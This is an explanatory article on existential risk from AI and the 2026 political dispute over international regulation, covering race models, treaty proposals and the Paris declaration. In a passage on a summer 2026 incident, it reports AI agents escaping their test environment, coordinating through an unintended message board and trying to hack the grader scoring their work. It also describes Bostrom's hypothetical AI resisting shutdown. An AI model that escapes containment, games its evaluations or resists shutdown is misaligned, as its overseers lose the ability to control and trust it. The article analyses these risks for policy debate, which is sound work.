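# Existential risk from AI and the demand for international regulation: the arguments and the political dispute

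## From a claim about risk to a demand for global rules

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In September 2026 a dispute over whether that risk calls for international regulation reached the United Nations. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, asked the Security Council on 23 September for safeguards on the technology their companies build, and Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that such worries were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". A day earlier President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United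 States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026).

The exchange mixed the question of how dangerous AI is with the question of what states should do about it. Many people who think AI could cause extinction or a permanent loss of control conclude that states must bind themselves by international agreement. *The link* between the risk and the remedy is the claim that anyone who takes the risk seriously must support international regulation. People reject this claim for different reasons. Some do not believe in the risk. Others do, but think that national law, a national lead over rivals, or a society better able to absorb shocks will be enough. Still others think global control of AI is the greater danger.

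### The terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defines it as a computer system whose cognitive performance far surpasses that of people in "virtually all domains of interest", a definition the Washington think tank Brookings quotes in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so a White House document with that phrase in its title may be about ordinary models. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. It need not be existential, since people might regain control or the system might be too weak to do lasting damage.

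A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot recall it. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Lawmakers sometimes use these totals to decide which models a rule covers.

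*Pacing* means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, distinguishes it from a halt because training continues while companies take the time to align their models (make them act as their developers intend) and outside evaluators confirm the result. A *binding agreement* is an international commitment that creates legal obligations for states, and *verification* is how the parties check each other's compliance.

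### Six claims

To get from the risk to the remedy, one has to accept six separate claims:

1. Advanced AI carries a serious existential risk.
2. Its developers will not contain that risk unaided.
3. Governments must therefore regulate it.
4. One government's rules are not enough.
5. The international rules must be binding.
6. Such rules are feasible, and less harmful than the risk.

Trump rejects the argument at its first step, calling the existential threat a "hoax" after Amodei urged companies to slow down (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). A milder view is that the question can wait. Brookings judged in July 2025 that superintelligence was remote and that "plenty of time" remained, because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That premise is now out of date. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI's growing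 ability to build the next generation of AI had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. Brookings had also accepted that protective measures would become necessary as systems approached human level, so its reasoning now points towards acting sooner. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objected to waiting for a different reason. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he pointed out that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up.

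David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks the companies can deal with the problem themselves. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they fear superintelligence, they can "agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies, and accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. Amodei argues that some useful forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support, so the dispute is partly about antitrust law. The rest is about incentives. Bengio cites fossil fuel companies and the drug thalidomide as cases in which firms profited while others bore the harm, and adds that developers who face great uncertainty can easily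 persuade themselves that they will find a solution in time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is much less friendly to Amodei than Bengio is, but shares the concern about incentives, calling a few unencumbered companies racing for market share "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

One can also accept that developers need oversight without wanting a law. On 29 September 2026 the White House gathered technology executives around an accord on "super intelligence". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, accepted internal and external audits and board scrutiny. These commitments were voluntary, although the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's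 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

Other groups ask only their own government for legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, joined a coalition that wrote to US Senate leaders on 16 September. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, the coalition describes the risks as "plausibly existential", argues that voluntary transparency will fall short, and asks for mandatory federal standards and independent audits. It does not ask for an international agreement. The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI took a similar position two weeks earlier in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which treats the summer's incidents with AI agents as a warning shot. Asking only for domestic law is weak evidence that a group considers it sufficient, because legislators can pass laws only for their own jurisdiction.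 The Future of Life Institute, for example, also signed the Senate letter, although it has campaigned for a halt to frontier development since 2023.

The disagreement over national rules is mainly about how long a slowdown would need to last. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. The forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that many years are necessary. A country with a sufficient lead might slow down alone for a year or two and stay ahead, but a slowdown of many years would outlast the American lead over China, so the United States would need China to slow down as well. Lifland (2026) therefore concludes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that international coordination is "likely required". Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a domestic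 slowdown would be enough, while acknowledging that Amodei never says so outright. This reading is debatable, because coordination with China is the third part of Amodei's own plan.

Many governments accept the need for international action without committing to binding rules. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), backed by 22 leaders and published by the President of Finland on 21 September, calls for mandatory testing and common standards, but asks UN members only to "explore creating an international institution".

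Finally, some may doubt that global rules would work or that their benefits would outweigh their drawbacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. These objections to a halt have much less force against an agreement on how to test models, which Amodei supports. At the Security Council, Kratsios objected far more broadly, to any new global structure.

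All six claims must be true for the argument to work, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, should give the whole chain about 26 per cent (0.8 to the sixth power). Such a person believes in the risk but is far from "committed" to international regulation, though the low figure does not settle what to do. Bengio argues that an outcome as bad as extinction deserves special attention even when experts disagree about its probability, and that uncertainty is a reason for precaution. The strength of this argument depends on the remedy. Precaution fairly clearly favours a treaty if the worst a failed treaty can do is waste money and delay some medicines, but it gives much less guidance if the treaty could itself bring about a permanent tyranny, as some opponents of global control fear.

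People do not always reason down the list in order, either. Someone who dislikes the idea of a world regulator may work backwards and decide that the danger is not real, a tendency psychologists call *solution aversion*. Others may want international rules on AI for different reasons, such as the risk that terrorists use it to engineer a pandemic, and have no view about extinction.

### Five kinds of rule

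Much of the argument is confused because "regulation" covers very different things. A *ban* forbids an activity, either permanently or for a fixed time. A temporary ban is usually called a pause or moratorium. A *red line* is a ban on a particular use or behaviour that does not restrict the rest of AI development. In September 2025 more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, asked for international "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*.

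A *licence* forbids an activity unless an authority has first given permission. Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*), and the "approval process" that Sacks objects to would in effect be a licence. The important difference from liability is who bears the burden of proof. An applicant for a licence must show in advance that a system is safe enough, whereas under product liability an injured party must bring a claim afterwards, which would be too late in the case of extinction. Amodei's November proposal falls between the two. It would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model, but only after finding that the model posed an unacceptable risk.

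A *standard* specifies how to carry out an activity that remains legal, such as which tests to run or how well to protect a model's parameters from theft. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the United Kingdom would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. A *reporting duty* only requires a developer to disclose something, such as a serious incident, and leaves others to decide what to do next. A *voluntary pledge* may contain any of these things, but nobody can enforce it in court. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, and Amodei has asked governments to require the same of every frontier company.

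How strict a rule is, whether it is binding and how many countries it covers are separate matters. A treaty might only oblige its members to share incident reports, and a single country might ban superintelligence within its borders. These distinctions matter especially for the last of the six claims. A worldwide ban on training above some amount of compute would need inspectors or some other way of finding hidden data centres. A duty to report incidents would need much less checking, though a state could still conceal them. Evidence that one of these rules is workable is therefore weak evidence about the other. Their dangers differ too, since the fear of global surveillance is a serious objection to some bans but a fairly weak one to a shared incident register.

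### How the warning acquired a remedy

The warning is decades older than the current campaign for rules. Brookings traces it to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called this prospect a "technological singularity" and expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrated the danger with a machine whose only goal is to produce paper clips. The machine takes over resources that people need, and it has a reason to fight anyone who tries to switch it off, because that would frustrate its goal. The danger comes from a badly chosen goal combined with overwhelming ability, not from malice. In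 the same year the physicist Stephen Hawking, writing with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, said that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories did not pause quickly, and it did not ask for a treaty. The laboratories did not pause. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from ones that could barely act in the world. Amodei compares the exercise to studying human psychology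 by experimenting on bacteria, and supports slowing down now because current models do show the failures that researchers need to study.

Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed, including Bengio, Altman and Amodei. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about pauses, licences and treaties could all sign it. Its two comparisons also suggest different kinds of regulation. The nuclear order rests on a binding treaty with international inspectors. The International Health Regulations, which govern the response to pandemics, also bind states but have no comparable inspectorate. Signatories of the 2023 statement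 had accepted the first of the six claims and some duty to act on it, but could consistently reject any of the other five.

Later appeals have been more specific. The 2025 call for red lines asked for international agreement by a fixed date. On 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that companies "could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might then advance beyond human understanding and control. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* calls the request "vague". The criticism is partly fair, because the signatories wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing AI down together but left open whether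 any state should be legally bound to use them.

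## The case for a binding international treaty

Some campaigners go much further than the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". They want governments to sign a treaty banning the development of superintelligence in every country before anyone can build it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, make the starkest case. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) calls universal death "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with techniques remotely like today's. Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence banned, as does Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine *Persuasion*, Miotti (2026)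 argues that no technical solution is in sight that would keep people in control of AI vastly more capable than themselves.

Bengio is less certain of disaster, but in 2025 he joined more than 800 prominent people in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public consents. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also signed. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), Browne compares today's situation with the 1940s, when physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists went ahead with the test after calculating that the danger was negligible, but Browne writes that today's leading AI scientists say they know of no way to control superintelligence.

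These campaigners prefer a ban to a safety standard because nobody could yet write a standard that worked. Miotti points out that engineers grow AI systems from data and do not understand the result, and quotes Amodei's estimate that researchers understand about 3 per cent of what happens inside a model. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI (2025) argues for stopping early by comparing AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but cannot see where it is. Someone who expects researchers to solve the control problem with a year or two of extra work could accept all this and still prefer Amodei's pacing to a ban.

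### Safety as a weakest-link good

Most safety laws work within a single country. A ban on a dangerous drug, for example, protects that country's patients whatever its neighbours allow. Domestic law would not give the same protection against artificial superintelligence (ASI), because "a rogue ASI would not respect any border", as Bengio puts it. Scher concludes that if a system built in any country threatens people in every country, the treaty has to cover all of them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives two further reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably need several countries' help, and competition between states could lead each of them to neglect safety.

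Economists call this kind of problem a *weakest-link public good*. A public good is something that benefits everyone and from which nobody can be excluded, such as clean air. In the weakest-link kind, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the idea in 1983 with an island whose residents each maintain a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, including residents who built their stretches high.

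Suppose five developers are each building superintelligence. Four are careful and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while the fifth is careless and has a 30 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 33 per cent. Eliminating the risk at all four careful developers would reduce this only to 30 per cent, while making the careless developer as careful as the others would reduce it to about 5 per cent. Miotti similarly argues that even if a brilliant scientist solved the control problem, there would be "no one to stop a different company, or country" from rushing ahead.

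A developer who neglects safety might win an enormous prize, whereas a resident of Hirshleifer's island who neglects the wall saves only some work. Treaty supporters therefore want the rules to be binding as well as global. Those who favour a national lead often expect the first careful developer to use its AI to protect everyone else. Safety would then be a *best-shot* good, for which only the largest contribution counts, and a treaty covering every country would matter much less. Yudkowsky, Soares and Miotti reject this view because they think nobody could control such an AI.

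### A two-state game

According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, many philosophy students who fully grasp the argument for extinction risk from AI first ask why anyone is still building it. The usual answer is that AI is an arms race, and a simple game shows when that answer is right.

In a simple model with invented payoffs, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. A state that races alone gets 100 and leaves its rival with 10. If both race, each gets 50. But if either state races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves each state with −200 instead of these payoffs. A state that races alone therefore has an expected payoff of 100 × (1 − *p*) − 200 × *p*, or 100 − 300*p*.

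| What the states do | Payoff without catastrophe | Expected payoff at *p* = 5% | Expected payoff at *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 | 60 |
| One races: the racer | 100 | 85 | 40 |
| One races: the state left behind | 10 | −0.5 | −32 |
| Both race | 50 each | 37.5 | 0 |

At 5 per cent, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 85 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 37.5 instead of −0.5 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 37.5 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Promises alone will not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise, so the treaty needs enforcement. A penalty of more than 25 would remove the incentive to race while the rival holds back.

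At 20 per cent, a state that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, since racing alone now yields only 40. But if it expects its rival to race, it will also race, because racing yields 0 and holding back yields −32. This is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Both states want the treaty to succeed, and each mainly needs to know that the other is complying. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival's restraint once *p* exceeds about 13 per cent, the point where 100 − 300*p* equals 60.

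A state can still need a lot of assurance that its rival will hold back. If *p* is 20 per cent, the state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 62 per cent likely to do the same. This threshold rises to 87 per cent when *p* is 15 per cent, and falls to 15 per cent when *p* is 50 per cent. A greater danger therefore makes a treaty easier to sustain even when the parties distrust each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies the same reasoning to companies and explains that the change of game matters because any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not vice versa.

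In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who understood that AI development is "a race to suicide" would want to join a treaty out of fear for their own lives. They say that people who expect countries to defect are imagining a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to take those odds, but argue that the real odds are far worse.

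The game as it stands does not quite support them. It assumes that a second racer adds no risk, because the first has already exposed both states to the catastrophe. A state that is sure its rival will race should therefore race too at any *p* below 100 per cent. This assumption understates the risk of racing. If each racer instead brings its own independent chance of catastrophe, a state does better to hold back whatever its rival does once *p* passes 16 per cent. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger if every additional project adds danger, as the weakest-link argument implies.

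### How competition wears down safety

The two-state game holds *p* fixed, but competition can itself make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of this effect. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

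A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is large, a team gains little by skipping them.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the one case in *n* that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams take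 full precautions if that figure is 1 or more. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams *n* or the enmity *e* between them rises.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
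|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The effect of information on risk surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When every team can see every other's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is almost none if the second team is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the big risks, and they seldom win. This usually makes private information safer than full information, but the reverse can be true where skill matters little and enmity is low. Adding more teams can also slightly reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal.

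The results on enmity and the number of teams are encouraging for a treaty, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, mergers and agreements as ways to move away from the race. The result on information is less favourable, because inspectors might reveal to each side how close the other is. But the model describes teams that have made no agreement. Under a treaty, information about compliance provides assurance, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. The main danger is probably that a treaty collapses after its inspectors have shown the parties that they are almost level.

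The model also has a serious limitation, because a disaster can never be worse for a team than a hated rival's victory. Extinction and defeat can therefore count the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. In its model, two states each either pause or race, and a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. Both states race if they consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. If winning brings only 70 per cent of the winner-takes-all advantage, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

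Most people would surely consider extinction far more than nine times as bad as a geopolitical win is good, so a moratorium looks easier in the model than its critics suppose. But when rivals are unequal in the model, a state well ahead may decide to pause while the one behind keeps racing for a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards. Those institutes are poor evidence of such fear in the United States under Trump, who dismisses the existential threat. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the moratorium, though readers can check the algebra.

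### Agreement about the danger

The outcome of the two-state game depends on whether the two governments put the risk above or below 13 per cent. Expert estimates fall on both sides, so two governments could consult reputable scientists and reach different conclusions about which game they are playing. Bengio cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave extinction-level harm a 5 per cent chance. Roussel and colleagues cite research in which between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50 per cent.

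A single state that doubts the risk is enough to start a race. If state A believes that *p* is 20 per cent and state B believes that it is 5 per cent, B will race whatever A does. A will then race as well, although by its own estimate both states fall from 60 to 0. Bengio has a similar worry that leaders may give more weight to the familiar danger of a rival's supremacy than to a loss of control that they regard as speculative.

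The 13 per cent threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If each state would lose 1,000 instead of 200, the threshold falls below 4 per cent, and even a government that accepts the median researcher's estimate should prefer mutual restraint. Governments therefore do not need to agree on the exact odds if they all take extinction seriously enough. This considerably strengthens the case for a treaty, but only with leaders willing to act on a small probability of an enormous loss.

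Yudkowsky and Soares want enforcement against states that are not convinced of the danger. They imagine the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom announcing that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives. If a state persisted, the coalition might have to use force, and they cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. Miotti prefers to mention export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Such threats would lower the payoff from racing and could hold a treaty together even when one state doubts the danger. However, they require several great powers to be convinced already, and they carry a risk of war, which the game leaves out.

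The nuclear record gives these proposals only moderate support. Miotti notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, but deterrence may explain that better than non-proliferation does. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, whereas a single successful violation would defeat a ban on superintelligence. Scher argues that states have more reason to accept a treaty on AI, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, while a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage. But Scher also admits that AI looks far more profitable than anything governments have banned before. The chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out to protect the ozone layer had a market of around $10 billion, while the chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a market's size against a company's share value,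 but the financial temptation is still greater with AI.

### States as single players, and a catastrophe that spares no one

Game theory treats each state as a single actor with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues concede that policy comes out of many contests within a country, and that an American party facing an election every four years may put short-term advantage ahead of national survival. A company might also gain from a race that harms its country. Katzke and Futerman (2024) raise a more worrying possibility in *The Manhattan Trap*, that the few people who controlled a superintelligence could use their decisive advantage over fellow citizens, as well as over foreign rivals, to stage a coup. A leader might therefore want to race even when the country as a whole should not. A treaty can partly address this by binding companies and officials through domestic law, but it cannot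 easily bind a head of government who has decided to cheat.

Assurance is harder with more than two players. Suppose a state has five rivals, each independently 90 per cent likely to hold back. The chance that all five do so is 59 per cent, just below the 62 per cent confidence that a state in the game needs when *p* is 20 per cent. A treaty that would be stable between two superpowers might therefore fail because of a third. Bengio adds that poorer countries would have little reason to sign unless the treaty shared AI's economic and scientific benefits with them and ruled out using AI for domination.

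The argument also assumes that a catastrophe hits the winner as hard as everyone else. This is true by definition if a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, but other disasters could harm some countries less than others. If leaders expect their own country's loss to be only 50 instead of 200, the threshold for switching from enforcement to assurance rises from 13 to about 27 per cent. Warnings about cyberattacks or engineered diseases are therefore weaker arguments for this kind of treaty than warnings about loss of control, however likely the attacks are.

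Leaders may also fear defeat as much as extinction. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. That government will build if it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. In the two-state game, when *p* is 20 per cent, the confidence a state needs in its rival rises from 62 to 91 per cent if it rates defeat as badly as catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman still think cooperation is the rational choice, because a superintelligence powerful enough to overwhelm a nuclear-armed rival would also be the hardest to control and the most likely to provoke an attack before it was finished. They recommend a verification system to reduce each side's fear of the other.

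Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, since rivals could steal the model, sabotage the data centre or follow closely behind. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoffs from racing until racing is no longer the best choice against a rival that holds back. Together, the two papers make racing hard to defend, because an advantage large enough to justify the race would also make it more dangerous, while a smaller one would hardly justify it. But neither paper measured its payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will.

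### LeCun's jet engine

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, thinks rules for superintelligence are premature because safety work needs a design to work on, and no design for superintelligence exists. In 2024 he compared the demand for such rules to someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on the safety of aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at almost the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented. Once it existed, engineers made flying extremely safe through decades of gradual improvement.

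Bengio's point about how long treaties take to set up answers only part of this objection. An early treaty could still be a bad one if its drafters do not understand what they are regulating. This is a good objection to detailed standards but a weaker one to a ban, which needs much less technical knowledge. Lawmakers in 1925 could not have written airworthiness rules for jets, but they could have banned building them. That would have been a terrible mistake, and LeCun's supporters can fairly say that a ban on superintelligence might be another.

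Whether engineers could make AI safe as they did aircraft depends on whether people could recover from the first serious failure. An air crash kills those on board, and investigators study the wreckage to make the next aircraft safer. Bengio doubts that people would get many such attempts with a superintelligent system, which could find loopholes in laws and instructions faster than people could close them. LeCun's premise that engineers do not yet have powerful systems to study is also weaker now. Miotti reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. LeCun could reply that such systems still do not have the design that will lead to superintelligence, and that engineers have been able to recover and learn from the failures so far. Treaty supporters expect failures to become unrecoverable at some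 level of capability that nobody can identify in advance.

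## The case for international cooperation without a ban

Governments that do not know at what point AI becomes dangerous could let development continue while they try to find out together. They could test each new frontier model to a common standard, tell one another when something goes wrong, and create a standing body that convenes them if models become too dangerous. The leaders of 20 countries asked for roughly this in September 2026. This approach appeals to people who accept that humanity could lose control of AI but think that a ban would sacrifice too much or never attract enough signatories.

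An incident that summer made the proposals more urgent. During internal security tests, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) reports that investigators counted about 1,200 AI agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had intended them to have. Some 700 of them joined the attack, trying to hack the grader that scored their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A ban on superintelligence would not have covered OpenAI's models, but outside evaluators and prompt reporting might have helped.

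### The September call

The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the President of Finland published on 21 September, has three clauses, addressed to companies, governments and UN members.

The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Although they call the testing mandatory, they address this clause to the companies and do not ask any government in the text to require the testing by law.

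Governments and regional organisations would coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They would also make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This partly addresses Bengio's point that poorer countries need a reason to join, and Kenya and South Africa are among the signatories.

The most ambitious clause, on the United Nations, describes an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. However, the leaders ask UN members only to explore creating it, and they do not suggest what states would have to do once they met.

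Reports differ on how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did the other three permanent members of the UN Security Council (France, Russia and the United Kingdom). The signatories were therefore asking for control over models built mostly by companies in other countries.

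### The Paris declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France persuaded some of those companies to sign a declaration alongside governments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six countries because it came out before Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were added. It lists ten companies because it includes Sakana AI, a Japanese company that the Dutch list omits. By 10 November, 24 countries had signed at least one of the two texts, but only five had signed both.

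US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

Nothing in the declaration is legally binding. The Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement, and it has no deadlines or penalties. The promises also vary a good deal in strength:

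| Subject | What the signatories promise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and risk management | All commit to establishing a common framework | No date, and the contents are still open |
| Test results | All agree to publish findings in a standard format | Covers only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Safety standards | All commit to strict compliance | Covers only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
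| Outside evaluation | Developers commit to support it "where appropriate" | Must be consistent with existing practices |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers commit to have them, even during training and internal use | Covers only models within the developer's control |
| Removal of safeguards from models | Developers acknowledge the risk | No promised action |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments recognise that laws should clarify it | No promised law |
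| Whistleblowers | Governments commit to offer secure channels | Covers concerns about systemic risks |
| Serious incidents | All recognise the value of timely reports | They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The promise of shutdown mechanisms is the most concrete, though a developer cannot switch off an open-weight model that others have downloaded. The promise about outside evaluation is much weaker, because a company could probably keep it without changing anything. The promise to comply with national standards is legally binding only where a government has made those standards law.

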